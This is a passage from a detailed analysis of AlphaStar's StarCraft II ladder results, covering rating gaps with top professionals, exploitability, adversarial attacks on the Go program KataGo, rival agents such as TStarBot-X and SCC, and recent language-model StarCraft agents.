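About 60 to 220 players on the European ladder ranked above each of AlphaStar's three agents, depending on the agent's race. The 99.8 percent figure is therefore little evidence of how AlphaStar compared with tournament winners. It also comes from games in which most opponents did not know they were facing a program and had no chance to study it.

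### How large was the gap?

Neither the *Nature* paper nor DeepMind's blog post gives ratings for the world's leading players, and the figures from 2019 are informal. In a Reddit discussion of the paper, archived by the writer gwern, one user put the top professionals above 7,000 MMR and Serral, the 2018 world champion, above 7,300. The user named no source, so these numbers are only approximate. They are plausible given that TLO, a professional but not a contender for the world title, was rated 6,336.

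With these ratings, the formula behind MMR gives AlphaStar Final the following chances of winning a single game:

| Agent | Against TLO (6,336) | Against a player rated 7,000 | Against a player rated 7,300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss (6,275) | 46% | 10% | 4% |
| Terran (6,048) | 31% | 5% | 1% |
| Zerg (5,835) | 19% | 2% | 0.5% |

The Protoss agent's rating has a 95 percent range of 5,970 to 6,580, which would give it a 3 to 23 percent chance of beating a professional rated 7,000.

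Tournament matches usually consist of several games, which helps the stronger player further. If p is the chance of winning one game and q is 1 − p, the chance of winning a best-of-five series is:

p³ (1 + 3q + 6q²)

The three terms in brackets stand for series that end 3–0, 3–1 and 3–2. With p = 0.10, the result is a little under 1 percent.

AlphaStar's Protoss agent was rated nearly level with TLO, a professional. One player in the forum thread *AlphaStar paper is out* was therefore too harsh on it in dismissing AlphaStar's ratings as typical of StarCraft commentators, not professionals. But professionals vary widely in strength. If Serral's rating was 7,300, TLO would have won only about one game in 22 against him.

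It is hard to tell whether longer training would have closed the gap, because the ratings of AlphaStar Mid and AlphaStar Final are too uncertain to show how fast the agents were still improving. The Reddit user who gave the professionals' ratings guessed that this agent would not become competitive with the best players under the new restrictions.

### Games against known professionals

AlphaStar Final often played professionals on the ladder, Scientific American reports. It won some of these games and lost others, rather than going "50-0 against pros", according to Irpan's *Brief Update on AlphaStar Predictions* (2019). The *Nature* paper shows the opponents' ratings but not their names, so it gives no separate record against professionals.

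Players discussed a ladder game between AlphaStar and Riccardo "Reynor" Romiti, who finished second in the 2019 world championship. According to a contributor to the Blizzard forum thread, Reynor attacked early with a bunker, a Terran fortification, and AlphaStar did not respond usefully. The contributor adds that when Reynor removed the bunker, AlphaStar expanded to a more distant site instead of the one next to its main base. This is one hostile viewer's account of one game, but the failure it describes is specific enough for anyone with the replay to check.

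The earlier 5–0 win against MaNa is weaker evidence about how AlphaStar compared with the very best players than it may seem. Korzekwa (2020) notes that MaNa apparently finished 13th in the 2018 World Championship Series Circuit, which did not include the separate South Korean competition, and that beating him did not make AlphaStar the stronger player in general. Korzekwa's timeline still dates "superhuman" performance in StarCraft from that match, because he compares players by their ability to beat each other directly. "Superhuman" is a generous label, since at least a dozen people had better results than MaNa.

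### Did AlphaStar beat Serral?

According to Digital Trends (2019), people could try to beat AlphaStar at BlizzCon, Blizzard's fan convention, in early November 2019. The forum post *At what point is Ai judged to have “superhuman performance”* claims that AlphaStar beat Serral in a best-of-five series, and appears to refer to the BlizzCon version. The post links to a video of the games, but its text does not give the score, the races or the conditions.

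Such a result is very surprising given the ratings. If Serral was rated 7,300, the Protoss agent had about a 4 percent chance of winning each game and roughly a 1 in 2,400 chance of winning a best of five. Even if Serral's true strength was only 7,000, the agent's chance of winning the match was below 1 percent.

If the series took place as described, luck alone probably doesn't explain the result. The ratings could be misleading, AlphaStar's style could have caught Serral unprepared, or the version at BlizzCon could have differed from the one on the ladder. A convention is also a poor place for a serious test, since a professional may have to play on an unfamiliar keyboard and mouse. Without knowing the conditions of the series, we can't give this claim more weight than the 90 ladder games.

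A series win would show that AlphaStar could beat a top player who had little experience with it, but not that the player would lose again after studying its replays for a week. The post argues that people can reliably beat AlphaStar with tactics designed for use against a program.

### Was the StarCraft II challenge complete?

Scientific American reported that DeepMind considered its benchmark met and the StarCraft II challenge complete, but that AlphaStar had not beaten the world's best player, as programs had in chess and Go. David Silver, who co-led the project, told the BBC that the lab "may rest at this point".

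Dave Churchill, a computer scientist at Memorial University of Newfoundland who works on StarCraft programs, disagreed. He called AlphaStar the strongest program for any StarCraft game so far, but "not yet even close to playing at a world champion level". He also thought it was vulnerable to strategies it had not encountered before.

Jon Dodge, an AI researcher at Oregon State University, told the same reporter that he had not expected AI to be "essentially" superhuman at the game so soon. His disagreement with Churchill is largely about the standard of comparison. AlphaStar was better than almost every human on the ladder, but Churchill was comparing it with the few people at the top, and the ratings support him.

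DeepMind was free to set Grandmaster level as its goal, and reaching it was a major advance. But "complete" misleadingly suggests that nothing important remained to be done, when the program would probably lose nine games out of ten to a leading professional. According to AI Impacts, Oriol Vinyals, who co-led the project, said in March 2018 that he didn't know whether the agent would be able to beat the best players.

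Some well-informed observers had expected more. In February 2019, Irpan thought there was over a 50 percent chance that AlphaStar would beat any professional in a best of five within a year, even with limits on its speed. When Blizzard announced the ladder trial in July, he expected AlphaStar to "beat everyone in blind games". DeepMind usually announced results only when it was very confident in them, so he took the announcement as a sign that success was already certain. He later called the July prediction "rather decidedly wrong" and came to think that DeepMind may have announced the trial partly for legal reasons.

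### The experts' milestone

One standard that DeepMind did not choose comes from a 2016 survey in which AI Impacts asked AI experts when a program would beat the best StarCraft II players at least half the time while receiving only a video of the screen. The median respondent gave a 50 percent chance that this would happen by 2021.

AlphaStar did not reach this milestone, for two reasons. It received a list of units and their properties instead of video, so it never had to recognise anything on a screen. The Protoss agent also had only a 10 percent chance of beating a player rated 7,000, and would have needed another 725 rating points to reach 50 percent.

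After talking to people who knew more about machine learning, Korzekwa wrote in September 2019 that meeting the video requirement seemed within reach and that the survey's forecast was still reasonable. If he was right, AlphaStar's shortfall in playing strength was more important than its failure to meet that requirement.

After the January broadcast, Korzekwa also informally surveyed friends, colleagues and members of an effective altruism group. Most respondents expected a program to beat the best humans within two years, without the existing caveats. He warned that he had not worded his forecasting questions carefully enough to support firm conclusions. Still, the answers show that many respondents took the wins over TLO and MaNa as a sign that the remaining problems were small.

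### The case for and against blind games

The trial's main limit, which Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge, is that its conditions "do not directly measure AlphaStar's susceptibility to exploitation under repeated play". They chose blind games to estimate AlphaStar's strength under roughly constant conditions, in which neither side adapts its play to what it has learned about the other.

Keeping AlphaStar anonymous was a reasonable choice for measuring a rating. If opponents had recognised it, some would have tried odd tactics, others would have copied a trick from a video, and a few might have lost on purpose. The result would then have depended on how quickly news spread, and DeepMind could not have compared it with the ratings of human players, who mostly meet strangers on the ladder. Vinyals and colleagues also note that people often play under anonymous account names.

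But the blind trial gave nobody a fair chance to look for flaws. In the forum thread, one player argued that opponents couldn't prepare for AlphaStar's unusual armies, such as Marines without upgrades alongside large numbers of Banshees. The player called its ratings a "high water mark" that would fall quickly once people knew what they were facing. The player added that it would have been fair to let opponents study AlphaStar's replays, since AlphaStar had learned from 971,000 replays of human games.

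Another player in the thread objected that a critic of the anonymous games used an unreadable "barcode" name himself. The critic replied that the number of games matters more than the name, and that AlphaStar had played too few games to give anyone a reason to prepare for it.

Both sides have a point, because they are talking about different properties. A rating measures a kind of average:

average strength = Σ w(B) × P(A beats B)

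Here A is the agent, B is a possible opponent or strategy, and w(B) is how often A meets it. Exploitability depends on the worst case instead:

worst case = the smallest P(A beats B) over all B

A serious flaw hardly affects an agent's average results as long as few opponents know about it. Suppose someone discovered a trick that beats the Protoss agent in 90 percent of games. On the ladder, the agent won 25 of 30 games, or 83 percent, against opponents who averaged about 5,725 MMR. If one in five of them had used the trick, its win rate would have fallen to 69 percent and its rating from 6,275 to about 6,000. If all of them had used it, the same agent would have been rated about 5,000, well below Grandmaster level.

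A reply to the forum post about Serral suggests reporting two numbers: the rating of the highest-ranked person a program beats in more than 40 percent of games, and the rating of the lowest-ranked person who beats it in more than 60 percent. Under the MMR model, both would be about 6,420 for the Protoss agent. If a much weaker player can consistently beat the program with a special tactic, the second number drops while the first stays the same. The ladder trial gave a good estimate of the first number but almost no information about the second.

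The second number matters a great deal for a comparison with professionals, who play for prize money against named opponents whose earlier games they can study. Korzekwa observes that nobody wins professional matches by making the other player repeat an obvious mistake. A player with such a flaw would have to correct it or stop winning. AlphaStar did not learn between ladder games, so it would have kept the flaw.

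### What flaws did viewers find?

Players began analysing AlphaStar's replays in the summer, after they had identified its accounts, and continued when DeepMind released the games in October. They described several kinds of mistake:

- **Trapping its own units.** In one game, the Terran agent surrounded newly built units with its own factories, so that they could not leave the base. Terran players can lift such buildings into the air and move them. AlphaStar destroyed one of them instead, and then began to rebuild it before the units had got out.
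- **Poor answers to air armies.** Some viewers thought that AlphaStar struggled against opponents who switched to large numbers of aircraft, and that it handled the late stages of a game badly in general.
- **Falling for the same trap.** In a long game between the Terran agent and a Zerg player, AlphaStar repeatedly chased small groups of units and left a base undefended.
- **Failing to finish a won game.** A contributor to the Blizzard forum thread describes AlphaStar destroying a Protoss player's two main bases and then going home, although the player had another base that was still sending out aircraft.
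- **Keeping to its plan.** Several viewers complained that AlphaStar carried out a few openings very well but rarely changed its strategy after scouting the opponent's.

MaNa wrote in DeepMind's announcement that as a professional he could "still spot some of the system's weaknesses". He did not name them, but as an adviser to the company he had no reason to exaggerate them.

Irpan described a rough consensus that AlphaStar had clear gaps in its knowledge of the game but won anyway through very good control. He did not blame AlphaStar for this. A chess program can become superhuman only by finding better moves, but in StarCraft a mediocre plan can win if the player carries it out well enough. Training a program only to win therefore does little to push it toward better plans.

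These lists of mistakes may overstate AlphaStar's weaknesses, because viewers share the most striking moments. A collection of human Grandmasters' worst blunders would also look bad. Many of the summer replays were games by AlphaStar Mid, and another 17 days of training may have removed some of the flaws. By contrast, TLO said in DeepMind's announcement that AlphaStar was very skilled at assessing its position and knew exactly when to fight and when to retreat. He was a member of the team and therefore not independent, and good judgement in battles is compatible with poor planning over a whole game.

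The final trial gave no clear evidence for some viewers' theory that the Terran and Protoss agents were weaker against humans playing Zerg. According to the theory, the Zerg agents in the training league relied so much on early attacks that the other agents had too little practice against Zerg players who built up for a long game. In the trial, the Protoss agent's estimated rating against Zerg was 22 points above its overall rating, though a difference that small means little after 12 games. The Terran agent played too few games against Zerg to show a clear weakness. The theory may still be right about opponents who deliberately prolong the game, but few players in the blind trial had a reason to do so.

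### Why didn't the exploiters find these flaws?

The training league included nine exploiters, which were agents trained to find weaknesses in other agents before human players could. They made the main agents much more robust, but they had several disadvantages compared with a human looking for a way to beat AlphaStar.

A main exploiter could train for only about a day before its next reset, which gave it about 2 percent of the experience that a main agent gathered in total. An exploit that takes a week to learn would never have appeared in training, even if it won every game once learned.

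The exploiters also started from examples poorly suited to this purpose, because the imitation network learned from games between people, which contain tricks that work against humans. A tactic that depends on an opponent chasing the same bait ten times would be rare in those replays, since most people stop after the second or third time. An exploiter would have had to discover it through trial and error.

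Reinforcement learning finds a tactic only if some early, clumsy version of it sometimes wins. A person can act on a single observation. In January, for example, MaNa could repeat his transport attack as soon as he saw that it worked. An exploiter would have to find such an attack by chance and then learn to use it more often over many thousands of games.

The league also removed only mistakes that made its agents lose games. Viewers noticed that AlphaStar destroys small obstacles outside its bases, as people do to avoid clicking on one by accident in a later battle. AlphaStar can't misclick, so the habit is useless to it, but harmless habits can survive training. A clumsy arrangement of buildings may survive for the same reason if no league opponent exploits it, and a person who noticed it could then use it to win.

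Finally, when an exploiter succeeds, the main agent learns to beat that exploiter, but it may not learn to beat other versions of the same trick. DeepMind's test with strategies from outside the league suggests that it does learn this to some extent, though none of those opponents looked for AlphaStar's weak points.

AlphaStar had one protection against prepared opponents because it chose its orders at random, according to their probabilities, so an opponent could not count on seeing the same game twice. This helps against someone who has memorised one replay, but much less against someone who exploits a flaw that appears in most games.

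### What happened in Go

The best evidence on whether a very strong program can have such flaws comes from Go. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, an open-source program far stronger than any human. They kept KataGo unchanged while training a second program, the adversary, solely to beat it. The adversary won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo running at superhuman settings.

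Human amateurs could easily beat the adversary at Go. It beat KataGo by getting the program to form a large ring of stones around a small enemy group, then surrounding the ring from outside. KataGo did not detect the danger until it was too late to save the ring. The attack was simple enough for people to learn. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player and a co-author of the paper, used it to win 14 of 15 games without a computer's help during play.

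Fixing the problem proved difficult. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences, training a new adversary against each:

| Defence | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|
| Training KataGo on positions from the known attack | 91% |
| Nine rounds of training KataGo and adversaries against each other | 81% |
| A new program with a different type of neural network | 78% |

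The defences stopped some of the old attacks, but the new adversaries found others, mostly variations on the same ring. The second defence is especially relevant to AlphaStar because it resembles the training league's cycle of finding weaknesses and fixing them. Nine rounds were not enough to protect the Go program, even though the researchers knew what kind of attack to expect.

### How much does this say about AlphaStar?

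The results in Go show that a program can beat nearly everyone and still have simple weaknesses. KataGo had them even though it was superhuman and searched through possible moves before playing. AlphaStar did not search, was weaker than the best humans, and played a game with hidden information and far more possible situations, so it probably had at least as many exploitable flaws.

But the numbers for KataGo do not apply to AlphaStar. Wang and colleagues could play KataGo as often as they liked, and their adversary could use KataGo's network to predict its replies. AlphaStar's human opponents had neither advantage. A Go player can also take time over each stone, while someone using a trick in StarCraft II has to run an economy and defend against a fast, precise army at the same time. A trained adversary could therefore exploit some weaknesses that a person could not. AlphaStar's league also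 gave it far more varied opponents than KataGo had when training against itself, which may have removed the simplest flaws.

DeepMind could directly test whether AlphaStar would hold up against prepared opponents by freezing the three final networks, training a new adversary against each for several weeks without resets, and then asking professionals to try any strategies the adversaries found. A simpler test, with no further training, would be to have professionals study the replays and play a long series of games against an agent they knew to be AlphaStar.

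Such a series would not have to be much longer than the final ladder trial. Suppose that AlphaStar won 68 percent of the first 50 games and 40 percent of the next 50, after its opponents had learned its habits. The standard error of the difference would be:

√(0.68 × 0.32 / 50 + 0.40 × 0.60 / 50) = 0.096, or 9.6 percentage points

A drop of 28 points would be almost three times as large, so 100 games would be enough to detect it. Detecting a smaller drop would take more games, and one good player might need more than 50 games to find a weakness that a thousand players would find in a day.

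## Has anyone reproduced or surpassed the result?

No other group has published a ladder trial like DeepMind's. Several groups have trained StarCraft II agents with similar methods on less hardware. Some of these agents beat Grandmasters or professionals, but in arranged games against invited players and under looser conditions than AlphaStar had on the ladder.

### What can outsiders check?

With the *Nature* paper, DeepMind published pseudocode for the training methods, a detailed description of the network, the replays of AlphaStar's ladder games and the data from the ladder trial. It did not publish its training code or the agents' weights. Outsiders can therefore recalculate the ratings and study how AlphaStar played, but they can't play new games against it or train an adversary to beat it, as researchers did with KataGo.

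Liu used the replays to check AlphaStar's speed. In the Protoss agent's 30 final games, Liu counted an average of 200 APM and 182 EPM for AlphaStar, and 247 APM and 154 EPM for its opponents. All four numbers are within 7 percent of DeepMind's.

Liu also argued that these averages understate AlphaStar's advantage, because people spend more of their actions moving the camera. After subtracting camera movements, Liu put AlphaStar 58 percent ahead of its opponents in effective actions. But the game's counter already ignores camera movements, so Liu subtracted them twice. Without the second subtraction, the lead is 18 percent.

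The replays also show how little AlphaStar varied its play. Liu found that the Zerg agent opened 93 percent of its games by expanding and then building Ravagers, a type of ground unit. The Tencent paper *TStarBot-X* found that in games against other Zerg players, the agent built only four kinds of fighting unit. An opponent who knew this could have prepared for it.

In one game, a human Zerg player defended with Lurkers, which attack from underground and can't be attacked without a detector. AlphaStar's Protoss army moved back and forth in front of them for minutes, but AlphaStar never built a detector, though it could have. Liu concluded that AlphaStar can't reason from the rules of the game. One game is weak evidence for such a general claim, but it shows a gap in what this agent had learned.

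### What would the training cost?

The Register's *Thought you were good at StarCraft?* estimated the cost of renting AlphaStar's training hardware from Google:

384 TPUs × 44 days × 24 hours × $8 = $3,244,032

This estimate assumes that all the TPUs ran continuously and that DeepMind paid the 2019 list price of $8 an hour for each. DeepMind and Google share a parent company, and The Register expected that DeepMind had received a steep discount.

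The estimate also covers only the TPUs in the final training run, leaving out salaries, earlier experiments and the roughly 50,000 processor cores that ran the games. At an assumed one cent per core-hour, those cores would add about $530,000. The estimate is therefore roughly what an outsider who already knew exactly what to do would pay, not what the project cost.

### TStarBot-X: a copy of the league that got stuck

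Tencent's TStarBot-X plays only Zerg. Its developers trained it on a single map, Kairos Junction, for 57 days, with 144 graphics processors and 13,440 ordinary processor cores. By their count, AlphaStar's league processed decisions 30 times as fast, but that figure covers all three of AlphaStar's races. For each race, AlphaStar's training processed about eight times as many decisions in total as TStarBot-X's.

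The developers first copied AlphaStar's league on a small scale, with one main agent, two main exploiters and two league exploiters. In each of several attempts, the main agent settled within a few days on one of two early attacks, and the whole league used very few kinds of units.

Tencent's researchers blamed the exploiters' resets. On Tencent's hardware, an exploiter would have needed more than ten days to complete as many training steps as AlphaStar's exploiters did between resets. When reset sooner, the exploiters remained too weak to find flaws in other agents. Tencent's imitation network was also a worse starting point than AlphaStar's, since it sometimes lost to Platinum players.

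The developers then made four changes:

- **Specialised exploiters.** They trained six extra versions of the imitation network, each on human games with a particular unit or strategy, and started some exploiters from these.
- **Inheritance.** After a reset, an exploiter could continue from an earlier one that still won 20 to 50 percent of its games against the main agent.
- **Written rules.** They pushed the main agent towards a few obvious responses, such as preparing anti-aircraft units after it observes enemy aircraft.
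- **A moving reference point.** They added a penalty for departing from the agent's own version of about 12 hours earlier, because staying close to a weak imitation network was holding it back.

The moving reference point brought the clearest improvement. The experiment shows that AlphaStar's league design depends heavily on scale, but it doesn't show that the design is wrong, because nobody ran the experiment with DeepMind's resources.

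Four invited players tested TStarBot-X. It beat two Masters 11–0 and 13–0, but both specialised in other races and had to play Zerg. The two Grandmasters were a better test because they were experienced with Zerg. TStarBot-X beat one 7–0 and the other 4–1, winning 11 of 12 games. An agent no better than its opponents would do at least that well only about once in 300 attempts. The Grandmaster who won a game said the agent was not good at multitasking.

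TStarBot-X had no camera limit, which helped it, but it averaged 196 EPM, slightly fewer than the 211 of AlphaStar's Zerg agent.

An earlier version had to select units in one step and command them in the next, as people do. About half of its actions were effective, compared with 80 to 85 percent once a single action could do both. AlphaStar's actions also combined selecting and commanding, so its high share of effective actions is probably due partly to its interface.

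Tencent released its code and the trained weights, so outsiders can test TStarBot-X in ways that are impossible with AlphaStar.

### SCC: wins over professionals, but probably without a camera

In *SCC*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2020) describe StarCraft Commander, a Terran agent from the Chinese company inspir.ai. They trained it on one map, using a league with several main agents to make play more varied. Each agent learned from about 800 decisions a second, compared with AlphaStar's 50,000.

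StarCraft Commander (SCC) could not be tested on Blizzard's ladder, so its developers invited players from Diamond to Grandmaster to play five games each against versions of different strength. SCC won every game, then beat two top professionals 2–0 each at a live event.

These opponents were stronger than most AlphaStar met on the ladder, but the conditions were different. Wang and colleagues describe their setup as similar to that of the first AlphaStar, which had no camera. Liu inferred from videos that SCC also had no camera, and estimated its average speed at about 295 EPM. The estimate is rough because Liu took the midpoint of a wide APM range and converted it using AlphaStar's ratio of EPM to APM. If it is approximately right, SCC was much faster than AlphaStar's Terran agent, which averaged 183 EPM. SCC's wins are therefore closer to a repeat of AlphaStar's disputed victories over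 TLO and MaNa than of the ladder trial.

| | AlphaStar Final | TStarBot-X | SCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Races | All three | Zerg | Terran |
| Training maps | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Human replays | 971,000 | 309,571 | 105,034 |
| Games at once per main agent | 16,000 | 2,240 | 1,000 |
| Camera limit | Yes | No | Probably not |
| Average EPM | 183–211 | 196 | About 295 (Liu's estimate) |
| Human opponents | Anonymous ladder players | Four invited players | Invited players, including two professionals |
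| Games won | 61 of 90 | 35 of 36 | All |

The last row is weak evidence of which agent was strongest, because matchmaking paired AlphaStar with opponents of similar skill, while the other two teams chose which players to invite.

Wang and colleagues also trained imitation networks on 4,638, 15,579 and 105,034 human replays, and all three peaked at just over 70 percent wins against the Elite bot. The largest set helped only when each training step used more examples. The skill of the players made more difference than the number of replays. Training on 17,173 games by players above 5,300 MMR led to a peak of around 85 percent, about ten points higher than with a set of similar size and a lower MMR threshold.

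This seems to contradict Mathieu and colleagues, whose networks became worse when trained only on the best players' games. But selecting those games also made their training set about 40 times smaller, while Wang and colleagues kept the size nearly constant. Together, the experiments suggest that games by stronger players are better training data as long as there are enough of them. Both teams got their best results by training on all the games first and then fine-tuning on strong players' wins.

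### Other attempts

Liu's small-scale reimplementation never played against people. Its most useful result came from training agents on a simple task, building up a Protoss economy at the start of a game, with two different interfaces. To construct a building with human-like controls, an agent has to move the camera, click on a worker and click on a location. Liu counted about 3.5 × 10¹⁶ possible sequences of three such actions. The raw interface needs only one action, with about 17 million options. The agent with the raw interface learned the task, while the other made no visible progress. AlphaStar's interface therefore made learning much easier, in addition to any advantage it gave in the games themselves.

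Another low-budget project, *Applying supervised and reinforcement learning methods to create neural-network-based agents*, produced agents that could compete with some of the built-in bots. One agent had trained only against the Easy bot but was still moderately effective against the Hard bot.

The DI-engine team released DI-star, an open-source project that includes a trained Zerg agent people can play against on their own computers. The team calls the agent Grandmaster level, but did not base that label on a ladder trial.

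DeepMind's later study, *AlphaStar Unplugged*, presented a benchmark for learning from recorded games alone and was not an attempt to surpass the ladder result. It rated its agents against other programs, not people.

ROA-Star, by Huang and colleagues, changed the league by giving exploiters specific goals and training agents to work out the opponent's strategy during the game. Both changes address weaknesses that viewers had noticed in AlphaStar. Huang and colleagues describe their agent as superhuman and say they used far less computation than DeepMind, but they did not enter it on the open ladder. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* lists ROA-Star with TStarBot-X and SCC as work that improved league training.

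### Language models in 2025 and 2026

Recent research on StarCraft II has mostly turned to language models, which don't need weeks of training on the game. Researchers usually test them against the built-in bots, which have ten levels. The seventh, Elite, is the strongest that doesn't cheat, and AlphaStar's imitation network already won 96 percent of its Protoss games against it.

*JEV-Star* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, September 2026) combined two models. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made a plan about once a minute, and a faster model, JEV, used the plan to choose from a list of high-level commands such as "expand" or "attack". Ordinary code handled details such as where to put a building. The system won one game at level five, one at level six and two at level seven, then lost at level eight, where the bot has extra vision. A game cost $3.71 on average.

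JEV-Star's result is progress over a 2024 system using GPT-4 Turbo, which won 12 of 20 games at level five. But JEV-Star played only five full games, all as Protoss against Zerg on one map. It won 7 of 105 small battles in which it had to control individual units.

Other projects have tried to improve different parts of such systems:

- *World Models for Policy Refinement in StarCraft II* (2026) added a model that predicts the consequences of an action before the agent takes it. This raised win rates by 15 to 30 percent at levels five to seven.
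- *SC2Arena and StarEvolve* (2025) had language models give detailed orders themselves, without scripts to carry them out, and tested all three races.
- *AVA* (2025) used a model that also processes images. A small panel, including one professional, rated how human-like its decisions were, but these people were judges and not opponents.

A more successful approach is to have a language model write a program that then plays by itself. In *Compiled Agency*, Huang and Xiao (2026) gave coding agents a description of the game, access to the raw interface and an empty file. Their September 2026 results cover 16 test games per finished program. At Elite level, programs by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 won no games, those by Claude Fable 5 won 59 percent, and three by GPT-6 Astra won 12, 16 and 16 games.

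At the highest level, Cheater: Insane, Fable 5's programs won no games, while Astra's won 16, 5 and 12. Astra's best program won 59 of 60 games across all ten levels.

These programs have not played people, and beating a cheating bot is weak evidence of how they would do against them. Wang and colleagues note that programs had already beaten such bots by 2018 without reaching a competitive human level. The built-in bots follow fixed scripts, so a program can win by finding one plan they handle badly.

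Results in the original StarCraft, for which hobbyists have written strong programs for years, also suggest caution. *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026) gave language models one hour to write a program to play it. In October 2026, the best model's programs won only 7 percent of their games against three of the strongest human-written ones, partly because of the time limit.

Language models that play the original StarCraft directly do even worse. Swerdlow's *Brood War Bench* found that none played above beginner level in 171 matches. Older models tended to treat the game as turn-based and lost while they were still reasoning about what to do.

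### Has any program beaten top professionals under human-like limits?

As of early December 2026, there is no known match in which a program beat top professionals under human-like limits on speed, sight and control. SCC probably had no camera limit, and the conditions of AlphaStar's reported win over Serral are unclear.

Interest in the question also seems to have faded. In September 2026, Ma and colleagues listed agents trained specifically for the full game, all of which date from 2023 or earlier. *Learning to Play*, an October 2026 text on reinforcement learning in games, still uses AlphaStar's December 2018 matches as its StarCraft example.

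Researchers have run a more demanding kind of test in Generals.io, a much simpler online strategy game that also hides the opponent's moves. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent that came first in all ten weekly rankings on the game's open ladder during the trial. The agent also played the two highest-rated people repeatedly, which gave them a chance to learn its habits. It won 189 of 256 games against one and 32 of 50 against the other.
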